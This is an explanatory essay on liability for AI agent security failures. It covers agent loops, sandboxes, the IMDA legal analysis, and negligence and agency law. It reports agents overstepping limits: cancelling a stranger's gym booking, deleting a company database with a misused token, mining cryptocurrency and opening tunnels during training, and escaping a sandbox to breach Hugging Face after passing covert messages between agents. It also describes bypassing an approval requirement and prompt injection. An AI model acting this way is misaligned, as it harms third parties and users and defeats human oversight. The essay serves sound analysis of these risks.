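# Should End Users Be Responsible for AI Agent Security Failures?

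## What is an agent security failure, and who is involved?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal for typing commands. People use agents to write code, answer customers and book restaurants. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person can still decide whether to act on its text, but an agent that makes a mistake has already acted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report*, a review to which over 100 experts contributed, that agents' failures can do greater harm because people have fewer chances to step in.

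An agent security failure occurs when an agent's actions damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or computer systems. An agent that emails a medical record to a stranger damages confidentiality. One that rewrites a company's accounts damages integrity, and one that deletes a database or knocks a website offline damages availability. Booking the wrong flight may be an expensive mistake, but it is not a security failure.

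When such a failure follows a harmless request, somebody bears the loss. It could be the person who typed the request, the company that trained the model, or anyone involved in between. The agent itself cannot bear the loss because it has no legal personality or money.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. The user gives it a goal in ordinary words. The software around the model, called scaffolding, passes that goal to the model along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The scaffolding runs any requested tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next reply. The loop ends when the model replies with text alone.

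Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates this in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It then requests two files to read, edits one of them and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model writes a sentence reporting success. The user wrote one line; the software took five actions, and the user chose none of them. Larger tasks chain dozens of actions, and without a cap on turns or spending the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. (Some agents run for days and keep notes from one session to the next, which raises problems of its own.)

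So the user sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. Outsiders can also try to steer the agent by putting text where it will read it, because everything it reads, including web pages, emails and command output, goes into the same running text as the user's instructions.

### Permissions and containers

A permission is access or authority that someone gives to an agent, such as a password, a file folder or a spending limit. Agent software usually also lets people set rules for single actions, so that some run automatically, some never run, and others wait for an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm the step. In Claude Code, the model picks the tool and the settings determine whether the call goes ahead. According to Anthropic, the model receives a refusal like any other tool result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying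 a different approach is useful when a file has moved, but less welcome when someone put the obstacle there on purpose.

A container, or sandbox, is a restricted computing space in which the agent is meant to stay. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, permission rules operate within the agent's own program before a tool runs, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox regardless of what the command does. The University of Cambridge's guide for its engineers, *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, describes one such product. The product gives the agent access to the current project's files, a limited set of network destinations and anything the user deliberately brings in, but not to the rest of the disk, other programs running on the machine, or passwords that nobody has passed to it.

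Containers also differ in how well they confine an agent. An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host computer, and programs have escaped through flaws in that kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it considerably harder for an agent to reach systems outside its space (a container escape).

Many security failures don't require the agent to escape its sandbox. Docker, which makes the sandbox that Cambridge is trialling, warns that an agent can still affect its user through shared resources and permitted network channels. Anthropic says that any sandbox with an outgoing connection can leak whatever the agent can read, and that any agent with write access to a project can alter it. Some sandboxes also cover less than their users may suppose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines the agent's terminal commands, but the agent's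 tools for reading and editing files run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* adds that file and network limits only work together, because an agent with open network access can send out a secret key, and an agent with open file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Private users face a more basic difficulty, because a personal assistant is useful for its access to their email, calendar and perhaps payment card. Running the agent in a container doesn't control what it does with that access. Even in a sealed virtual machine, an agent that is allowed to send email can send a ruinous one.

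### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the user uses the agent to cause harm, as when a thief tells it to break into a shop's payment system. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. Few would excuse a person who gives such an order, even if the developer should also have trained the model to refuse it.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page could cause the agent to forward the user's inbox to a fraudster. Bengio and colleagues observe that such attacks are particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. The University of Cambridge tells its engineers that there is no reliable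 way to guarantee that an agent will never be manipulated like this.

Overreach can happen without an attacker, when an agent pursuing a permitted goal takes a harmful step that nobody asked for, inside or outside its container. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a real case in which an agent fixed a bug but could not get the required approval because the head of engineering was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way to deploy the fix without him.

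The US standards agency, NIST, makes similar distinctions. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks such as prompt injection from the risk that a model endangers data or systems even though nobody has tampered with it. One example of that risk is specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. The request also covers models in which someone has planted a hidden backdoor. For the user, a backdoor resembles prompt injection because another person's tampering turns a harmless request into a harmful act. The request excludes the deliberate misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

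Prompt injection and overreach are the hard cases for user responsibility because in both, the user asked for nothing wrong. The types of failure are not always easy to tell apart. "Free up space on my computer" is an innocent request, but an agent could carry it out by deleting the family photographs, and it is debatable whether that user asked for too much or the agent did too much. Similarly, someone who sees only a leaked inbox cannot tell whether an outsider's text or the model's own plan led to the leak without the agent's records, which the user may not have.

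### Who is involved, and what each controls

IMDA drew its list of parties from a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta who took part in a personal capacity. It offers the detailed version as a starting guide, not a settled position. IMDA's "system provider" is an agent provider, and its "tooling provider" is a tool supplier.

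| Party | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the language model | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool supplier: makes the tools an agent calls | The tool's code, security and access rules | When an agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| Agent provider: builds the agent and offers it to users | Standing instructions, choice of tools, security, features for approval and monitoring | How customers use the agent and rely on it; the quality of the data they supply |
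| Deployer: an organisation using an agent for its own purposes | What the agent may read, write and delete; extra safeguards; procedures for oversight | Flaws in the agent's design; failures of outside tools |
| End user: gives the agent its tasks | The goal and its context, limits stated in the request, monitoring, approval when asked | Flaws in the agent's design; failures of outside tools |
| Third party: affected without any part in the arrangement | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Every decision made by the others |

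IMDA also lists the platforms on which other firms build agents, and its longer version adds companies that coordinate multi-step workflows. Private users seldom deal directly with either.

The model developer, at one end of this chain, shapes how the model tends to behave but cannot know what a particular person will want from it, while the user at the other end knows the task but cannot change those tendencies. IMDA also identifies a gap between them, because an agent combines its model with memory, tools and outside systems, and the model developer will not have tested how those parts interact.

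The deployer's row includes the power to set permissions. In a company, an IT department can set them. At home there is usually no deployer, so the user has to set whatever the agent provider has not fixed in advance. Someone who installs open-source agent software such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant with broad default access to the user's device, is both deployer and end user. If she also connects the tools and writes the standing instructions, she takes over part of the agent provider's job. A subscriber to a hosted assistant is only an end user, while the company that offers it may be model developer, agent provider and host.

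Even for a single product, who has control can depend on where it runs. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's cloud service, Anthropic manages the virtual machine it runs in, and a separate relay holds the user's access token for GitHub, a site that stores code, outside the sandbox. When it runs on an individual user's own computer, the user chooses which sandbox to use, if any.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

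*Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* retells a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to show that "responsible" has several meanings. In the story, a drunken sea captain loses his ship. "Responsible" can refer to the duties he had as captain or to his having caused the loss. The word is similarly ambiguous in arguments about AI agents, where four meanings need separating: having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, having had a duty to take precautions, and having to pay.

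Suppose a man asks an agent to find out whether a shop has sent a parcel, and the agent breaks into the shop's order system to check. His request is a cause of the break-in, because without it the agent would not have broken in. The model's training and the provider's decision to give the agent a terminal are also causes.

Philosophers commonly tie blame to control and knowledge, so a user who neither chose the break-in nor had reason to expect it does not deserve blame for it. The user may still have had a duty to take precautions, such as reading an approval prompt before clicking on it. Whether they had that duty depends on what people in their position can reasonably do, and they could have neglected it even if the precaution would not have prevented the break-in.

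Law and contract determine who pays. A legal rule can make someone pay even if they did nothing wrong, which lawyers call strict liability. According to IMDA, the purposes of liability include compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct, and holding people to account. A rule may serve the first two without finding anyone at fault.

The argument "It was acting for you, so you must pay" is therefore incomplete, because causing a loss is not enough to show that someone must pay for it. The argument that the man owes nothing because he did nothing wrong is also incomplete, since the shop did nothing wrong either and one of the parties has to absorb the loss.

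### The user's loss and the stranger's loss

If an agent deletes its user's files or empties her bank account, the dispute is mainly between her and the companies that supplied it. She chose the agent, expected to benefit from it and accepted its terms of use, however much that acceptance should count. A stranger whose records leak did none of these things. Contract law reflects this difference in the doctrine of privity. IMDA explains that generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe obligations under it. Terms that put all the risk on the user may therefore settle a dispute between her and the provider, but they do not by themselves settle a stranger's claim against either of them.

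One can therefore consistently hold that a user who ignored a clear warning should bear the loss of her own files, and that the provider should compensate outsiders. One could also hold the reverse, that the provider should refund its customers while the user is responsible for outsiders' losses because she put the agent to work. A single incident can call for both judgements. When a hijacked email agent sends out the user's address book, for example, she and everyone listed in it lose some privacy.

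## How does an ordinary request end in a break-in?

On 10 August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported that a man's AI agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. The man, whom the ABC called Andrew, had wanted help with his bookings. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the ABC's reporters described the incident as possibly the first known autonomous cyberattack in Australia.

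### The gym waiting list

Andrew was using OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source assistant. OpenClaw has no language model of its own. Users install it, connect it to a model of their choice and give it access to such things as websites, calendars, email and payment services. Andrew ran his on Anthropic's Claude and messaged it over WhatsApp. The software came out at the start of 2026 and spread quickly. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* notes that some users soon reported that their agents had deleted emails and entire codebases. Anthropic had cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April because of the running costs.

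Andrew first asked the agent for a place in a popular gym class. The agent reported that it had found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, which Andrew had not asked for. (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent only offered to make such bookings, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it made them.) Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this on the person in first place and the cancellation "actually went through", so Andrew was now third.

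The Next Web, citing the ABC, reports that the agent cancelled a stranger's booking before Andrew asked about the waiting list. Axios, Tom's Hardware and The Indian Express report that it did so afterwards. In the first version, the agent cancelled the booking while testing what the software would let it do, and in the second it did so after a request to jump the queue. The agent's message is consistent with both versions, and Andrew didn't ask it to cancel anyone's booking in either.

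Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The booking software checked identity when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, and it rejected attempts to do either in another customer's name. Only cancellations lacked the check, so the agent could cancel a stranger's place but not restore it. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them. The agent apologised. Andrew then had it draft an email telling the software's supplier about the flaw. It asked for his approval before sending the email, which it had not done before cancelling the reservation.

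The story rests largely on Andrew's account and his messages with the agent. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism about the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. The booking company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to the ABC. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, issued a statement the next day, but ASD (2026) relied on the ABC's report and did not confirm it independently. It is also not certain which model the agent used. Steinberger told Information Age that nobody had specified the model, and that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. Willison (2026), quoting the agent's message on his blog, names the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

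If the account is accurate, the agent overreached against a third party without escaping a container. Andrew had given it internet access to deal with the gym for him. It sent requests to the gym's software, which accepted them. A sandbox around Andrew's computer would not have prevented this unless it also blocked the gym's website, which would have stopped the agent from booking a class at all.

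### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, who describes the task as routine. He published the agent's explanation, in which it acknowledged that he "never asked me to delete anything".

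The agent's access details did not match the system it was trying to use. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains. Crane says he did not know it could also delete stored data, and that Railway's process for creating it gave no warning. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were lost too.

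The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. So part of this failure was an ordinary mistake about what a command would do. The agent also quoted a standing rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. (Git is software that tracks changes to code.) Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, arguably didn't cover it, although the agent described the deletion as a violation. The agent's explanation is weak evidence about causes, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true.

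PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it instructions. People who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had deleted data immediately, as it did for the agent. In Railway's own account, Abdelwahab explains that the company had designed the screens people use so that destructive actions are hard to do by accident and easy to undo, whereas agents tend to use the API.

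The agent used a permission that PocketOS had created for another purpose without knowing how broad it was. As in the gym case, the agent did not break out of a container. Crane's request was as innocent as Andrew's, though Crane was a professional running a business, and the loss fell on his own company and its customers.

### Computing power diverted to mining

An agent at the Chinese technology company Alibaba left its container. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, a language model for agents, was trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Many of the tasks were programming jobs, each with a written description, an environment to work in and tests to check the result.

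Early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, they matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and executing code. The team could see from the records that the agent had started the actions itself. In one instance it had opened a remote-access channel to an address outside the company. It had also diverted processors from training to mining, which raised costs and exposed the team to legal risk.

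*Let It Flow* states that the task prompts contained no request for the channel or the mining, and that the tasks could be completed without them. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting a model use tools while optimising it for results. The matching records are good evidence that the agent did these things, but much weaker evidence of why. The team responded by building training tasks that contain a tempting shortcut, such as altering protected system files during a code edit, along with example solutions that avoid it.

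The case became widely known in March 2026, when outlets such as ETV Bharat covered it. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) reports that the firewall detected the problem before the team's own monitoring did. No consumer was involved. The model was still in training, and the people who set its tasks had also built it and paid for the processors.

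### When a laboratory sets the task

The most serious incident of 2026 also began inside a laboratory. SBS News' *Literally terrifying* reports that in July an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people build and share machine learning tools, and that Hugging Face detected the intrusion. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them.

According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference the following month that the agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's testing infrastructure. They had found that they could leave messages there for later agents, and used them to exchange credentials, strategies and ways of breaking into systems. OpenAI's researchers unknowingly wiped the messages while dealing with a server outage, but within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. They eventually got out of their sandbox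 and into Hugging Face's systems.

Other companies made similar disclosures that summer. Anthropic said that its models had compromised three real organisations. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, after Meta mistakenly configured the model's container with internet access.

These incidents show that current models can break into real systems without anyone directing each step, and that specialists can fail to notice for weeks. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when someone asks an agent to book a gym class. OpenAI's agents were being tested, and they built on what earlier agents had left for them. Few private users would set up such a group, so the incidents may overstate the risk of home use. They may also understate it, because OpenAI had a container, records and researchers who could reconstruct what had happened, and a person running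 OpenClaw on a spare computer may have none of these.

Responsibility is also easier to assign in a laboratory. OpenAI trained the model, ran the agents, set the goal and maintained the sandbox, so it held nearly every role in the earlier table. In the gym case, those roles belonged to different people, and the person who set the goal had the least influence over how the model would behave.

### From obstacle to intrusion

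Axios sees a common pattern in dozens of breaches, in which people set the goal and the agents kept looking for a way through when they hit a barrier. When a tool call fails, an agent often tries something else. Once it runs out of permitted options, it can either report failure or take actions its user would have ruled out.

Training influences which of these happens. If the score depends only on whether the job got done, permitted and forbidden solutions score the same, so the scoring doesn't train the model to choose the permitted one. *Let It Flow* warns that faulty scoring can also teach an agent to exploit weaknesses in the test instead of solving the task. ASD treats the gym case as an example of specification gaming, one of the risks on NIST's list.

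Developers can't train this persistence away without making agents much less useful. Axios reports that in the same week as the gym story, Anthropic announced that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after working through 650 failed ideas. An agent that stopped at the first error message would not have deleted a volume to try to fix PocketOS's credential problem, but it would also fix few bugs.

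Persistence leads to a break-in only if the agent is capable enough to find a way around obstacles. A weaker agent would have told Andrew that it could not move him up the list. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI did not create the gym's vulnerability but only found it faster than a human would. Both the gym's software and Railway's had weaker protections for instructions sent by programs than for people pressing buttons. A gym customer might not have discovered for years that cancellations lacked a check, but the agent found out in an evening. Bill Simpson-Young, who runs the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, told the ABC that the internet runs on software with holes in it, and that this arrangement breaks down once capable agents can operate at scale and speed.

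The break-in also happened partly because Andrew did not tell the agent to leave other people's reservations alone. Few people would think to say so, since a human assistant would take it for granted. TechRadar's Graham Barlow, quoted by The Next Web, now ends his prompts by telling the agent to do nothing that a normal customer couldn't do and to check with him before any step that can't be undone. That instruction would have prevented what happened at the gym if the agent had obeyed it. But the PocketOS agent had a written rule about destructive commands and deleted the database anyway. ASD lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries as separate sources of risk, and a better-worded prompt addresses only the ambiguity.

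Some requests have no legitimate solution. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the gym offered no proper way to move to the front of the queue, so Andrew had asked for something that only an improper step could deliver. Whether that puts Andrew at fault is disputed, but such requests make overreach more likely, because an agent that keeps trying after every permitted route fails has only forbidden ones left. Users often can't tell in advance which requests are like this. Someone who asks "Can you get me a table on Friday?" may not know whether the restaurant is full, and if it is, the request has no legitimate solution.

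The Alibaba case fits this account poorly. Mining cryptocurrency did not get the agent past any obstacle in a programming task, and the team reported that it contributed nothing to completing one. Perhaps the training had rewarded gathering resources, or perhaps the agent happened to start mining while trying out its tools. Either way, an agent can apparently take a harmful step even when nothing is blocking its task, so a user who assigned only easy and legitimate tasks would not be entirely safe from overreach.

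### How often it happens

News stories can't show how often this happens, because nobody reports the bookings that went well. They also miss some failures. Andrew found out about the cancellation because his agent told him. If it had written only that he was now third, he would probably have assumed that someone had dropped out, and the stranger would have had no reason to suspect an AI agent. The Next Web also cites WIRED's caution that most people have never used an agent and that mishaps attract more attention than adoption.

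Tests have a known number of runs, so they can be used to estimate how often agents take unauthorised actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, logged 19 such actions across 122 test runs, according to The Next Web. If each action came from a different run, just under 16% of the runs contained one. With so few runs, sampling error alone would then put the underlying rate between about 10% and 23%. If some runs contained several unauthorised actions, the share of runs affected was lower.

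AISI's testers saw overreach repeatedly in a small sample, which makes it hard to dismiss the gym case as a freak event or an invention. But the count of roughly one in six doesn't measure how often ordinary errands end in a break-in. The testers acted as the user, and testers studying overreach have good reason to choose situations that invite it, while most errands contain no tempting shortcut. "Unauthorised" also covers more than "harmful", since an agent can exceed its instructions without damaging anything.

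Even a far lower rate would matter to a regular user. Suppose, for illustration, that one errand in a thousand includes a harmful step and that errands are independent. Someone who delegates three errands a day delegates 1,095 a year, so the chance of at least one harmful step in that year is 1 − 0.999^1095, or about two in three. Each request would still be very safe on its own, and the user would be thinking only of that request when typing it.

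Any such rate will also change as models change. Steinberger may be right that the newest models refuse more often, since developers can train models to show restraint, as Alibaba's team set out to do. But newer models are also better at finding flaws, so when one does not refuse, it will be able to do damage in more ways.

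## Who is to blame when the prompt was innocuous?

IMDA's working group examined this question through a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI agent for a place in a class. A company, Y, offers the agent to the general public. Y's terms permit everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also state that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent a link to a document, hosted by a cloud provider, Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details, including a payment limit. She is more careful than most people would be. Whenever she sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as making a purchase or opening sensitive data that she has not already authorised.

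One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when bookings open at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get it, although Z has taken industry-standard security measures. The intrusion lengthens the outage, costs Z money and makes other people's documents public, and identity thieves then use some of the leaked data. In the reasoning it writes out before acting, the agent calls the break-in a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but notes that she is asleep and the class might soon be full.

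To win damages from a defendant for negligence, Z and the strangers must prove that that defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused them a loss that was not too remote. IMDA's group worked mainly from Singapore law, but the elements are much the same in other common-law countries.

### Did anyone owe the strangers a duty?

To decide whether a duty of care exists, Singapore's courts consider first whether harm to the claimant was foreseeable, then whether the two sides had a close enough relationship (proximity), and finally whether there are policy reasons against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and the strangers. Proximity was harder to establish. Company Y has no dealings with people whose documents are on the same servers as Alice's, and if it owes them a duty, it seems to owe one to everybody with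 data online. The model developer's connection to them is even more distant.

One reply is that companies that release software for use at scale are already expected to patch its security holes, and those patches also benefit people who aren't their customers. Another, which some members argued, is that control creates proximity, because whoever decides how an agent is built and used ought to have its potential victims in mind.

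Under the second argument, Alice is the least likely of the three to owe the strangers anything, because she controls the least. She is closer to Z, which stores her document, but has no connection to Z's other customers. Y's disclaimer doesn't obviously change this. A disclaimer may limit a company's duty or prevent one from arising, but the strangers never saw Y's terms. The group worried that if every company in the chain could disclaim its risks, the user would end up bearing all of those risks.

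### What should each of them have done?

A party breaches its duty by taking less than reasonable care, and IMDA starts from what each party controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow users' instructions, built in guardrails against illegal acts, and told downstream companies where these measures fell short, for example by disclosing how often the model stops to ask for confirmation. Company Y could have tested whether its agent follows instructions like Alice's and whether it tends to take illegal steps, and added safeguards if the results were poor. It could also have given Alice better ways to oversee the agent.

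The hypothetical does not specify whether Y or the developer did these things, and the break-in alone does not prove that they didn't, because guardrails can fail even when a company has been careful. Y warned Alice that the agent might act unexpectedly, but the warning was too general to help her, since the only precaution it suggested was not using the agent. IMDA acknowledges that it is difficult to say which specific risks a company should name for a general-purpose agent.

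The group proposed holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Negligence law generally compares a defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, so Alice's own ignorance would not excuse her if such a person would have known better. But because Y sold a general-purpose agent to the public, that reasonable person has no technical training. The group thought grading users by sophistication would be unwieldy, though courts can still adjust the standard to the individual, as they do when they expect more of executive directors than of non-executive ones. A security engineer with the same assistant might therefore have to do more than Alice.

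IMDA suggests two reasonable measures for a user: adding safeguards to the prompt and monitoring the agent. Alice added safeguards. Monitoring would have required her to stay up until midnight and watch the screen, and she could then have booked the class herself. The group questioned how much monitoring the law should require, because an agent that may act unexpectedly at any point needs constant watching, and the burden grows with every task people delegate. It is hard to find a breach by Alice on these facts.

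A more realistic case is a user who gave the agent no safeguards, but it is less clear whether that user is to blame. If most people have no idea that a booking agent might attack a server, a reasonable non-technical user would not think to forbid it. The standard depends on what ordinary people can be expected to know, so the same prompt could count as careless in a few years as stories like the gym case spread.

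The company that supplied the agent's browser tool has a good defence, because the tool correctly carried out the clicks the model selected. If Z was careless about security, a court could reduce its compensation for contributory negligence, and the people whose data leaked might also have a claim against Z. The group left open whether online services should now take precautions specifically against agents, such as CAPTCHA tests.

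### Did the breach cause the loss?

A claimant must also show that the defendant's carelessness made a difference. According to the agent's written reasoning, it considered Alice's usual instruction and set it aside, so leaving the instruction out would apparently have changed nothing. Alice might therefore escape liability even if she had carelessly forgotten it. The same evidence is worse for Y, because a control that did not rely on the model's judgement, such as a block that only Alice could lift, might have stopped the agent.

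But written reasoning is weak evidence of why an agent acted. A model generates its reasoning like the rest of its text, by producing likely continuations. The reasoning isn't a readout of the computation that selected the action, so it can omit something that influenced the action or include something that didn't. IMDA cites researchers on both sides of a dispute over how informative such reasoning is. Alice's agent at least wrote its reasoning before it acted, unlike the PocketOS agent, which explained itself afterwards when asked. The sentence about Alice being asleep could still be a plausible justification for a step the model would have taken anyway.

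Running the agent many times with and without Alice's instruction would give better evidence. If the agent broke in equally often either way, the instruction made no difference. But the claimants would need the same model version, the same settings and a copy of the situation at Z, and the companies they are suing hold most of these.

Causation is also difficult to prove because the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt all contributed to what the agent did. An expert with enough time, money and access can inspect ordinary code for a mistake. With a trained model, the fault may lie in the amount or quality of its training data, and there is no definitive measure of how much data is enough. Some members concluded that a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong. Others thought courts could manage, since they already divide fault between several careless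 parties and often deal with difficult evidence.

Both groups have a point, but they seem to have different claimants in mind. A company that lost millions can pay for experts and force its opponents to disclose documents, but someone who lost a few hundred dollars to an identity thief is unlikely to try.

### The type of harm and the manner of harm

Remoteness limits compensation to the types of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen at the time of the breach. The exact way the harm came about generally doesn't matter. The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked one into the hole. It exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them,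 so the boy won.

This rule is important for AI agents because people are often surprised by how they cause harm. IMDA gives the example of a company that uses an agent to trade. The company may have no reason to expect the agent to steal from other people's accounts, but it should expect that a trading agent could cause financial losses, if only by trading badly. On this view, the company cannot avoid liability by pointing out that nobody predicted the theft.

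Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. Almost any agent with access to money can foreseeably cause "financial loss", but hardly anyone who books a class could foresee "loss from an attack on a cloud provider". IMDA concedes that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it occurs. In Alice's case, the group found it arguable that the break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant that does everyday errands, which would make the losses too remote.

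Different defendants may be able to foresee different harms. Alice could foresee mostly harm to herself from a botched booking, such as a place in the wrong class or an unwanted charge on her card. She had no reason to expect that strangers' documents would be exposed, which is a different type of harm. A model developer is in a different position if its own tests have shown models getting around access controls. After the disclosures of summer 2026, a leading laboratory would struggle to argue that it could not foresee unauthorised access to other people's systems.

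Some members of the group went much further, arguing that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable and anyone who builds, deploys or uses an agent has accepted the risk. They added that giving an agent autonomy is a choice, so whoever gives it a browser, for example, should answer for what it does with the browser. Other members replied that foreseeability cannot limit liability unless it refers to a defined type of harm.

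The reply seems right to me as a matter of law and, more importantly, of common sense.

Knowing that something may go wrong doesn't tell anyone which precaution to take, and the broad argument would apply to Alice as much as to Y, since she had read that the agent might act unexpectedly. The argument is more persuasive when limited to a specific risk that a company can test for, such as agents sometimes getting around access controls that block a task. Developers also know far more about that risk than their customers do.

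If an agent causes a type of harm that nobody could have foreseen, the victim may have to bear the loss under negligence law. The group accepted that this could happen to Z and the strangers even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Whether somebody should pay anyway is a question of strict liability.

### The gym case

Andrew, whose agent cancelled a stranger's place in the queue for a gym class, is easier to criticise than Alice. Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked to move to the top of the waiting list when no legitimate feature allowed it. The Next Web objects that, on the ABC's account, the first cancellation came before he asked. If so, his request cannot have prompted it, and Roth's argument fails for the only cancellation the agent is known to have made. Other outlets report that he asked first, in which case his request may well have led the agent to look for a way up the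 list.

Even then, Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up. A human assistant would probably have taken this as a request to find out, and come back with a "no". But the distinction between type and manner gives Roth's argument some force. Moving from fourth to first in a queue puts three other people further back. Andrew could therefore foresee the type of harm, which was that other customers would lose out, though not the manner, which was that his agent would delete one of them from the list. Alice's request implied no loss to anyone except whoever would otherwise have got the last place.

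Engadget's Lawrence Bonk defended Andrew. He pointed out that booking things is the standard demonstration AI companies use to sell agents, and asked whether Andrew was supposed to tell the agent not to hack anything when he requested a gym class. This is a good defence of the original request, because someone who uses a product for its advertised purpose, in ordinary words, is doing what a reasonable non-technical user would do. It is a weaker defence of the question about the waiting list. Andrew also may not qualify for the non-technical standard, since he works for a company that sells AI products and ran OpenClaw himself, which made him partly his own provider.

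TechRadar's Graham Barlow blamed the gym's system, which he thought should never have been so easy to break. There is a strong case that its maker was careless. Only cancellations lacked an identity check, so the maker evidently knew how to build one, and the gym's customers were the obvious people to suffer from the omission. But several parties can be at fault for one loss, and the missing check doesn't excuse whoever used the gap. In Alice's case, by contrast, Z had taken standard precautions, so there is no similar party to blame.

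Barlow also wrote that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating". That may describe Andrew's agent, but Alice had told hers to ask first.

The stranger would probably recover nothing from a negligence claim against anyone, because such a claim requires damage and losing a place in the queue for a gym class is unlikely to count. The dispute over Andrew is mostly about moral blame.

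### Authority and ratification

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the Australian firm Thomsons, told the ABC that liability would depend partly on what the user had authorised. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) is bound by what she expressly authorised and by whatever her instructions imply. A request to book a class implies permission to log in, give a name and perhaps pay, but not to break into a server. Alice had also reserved high-impact steps for herself. A principal can also be bound if she leads an outsider to believe that the agent has her authority, but neither Z nor the gym relied on any such belief.

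These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because an agent in the legal sense has to be a person. IMDA's group briefly considered whether the rules could attribute an AI agent's acts to whoever had authorised those acts, but chose to concentrate on contract and negligence. Courts can treat an AI agent's conduct as carrying out the intention of the person who instructed it, but if the agent departs from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind the act.

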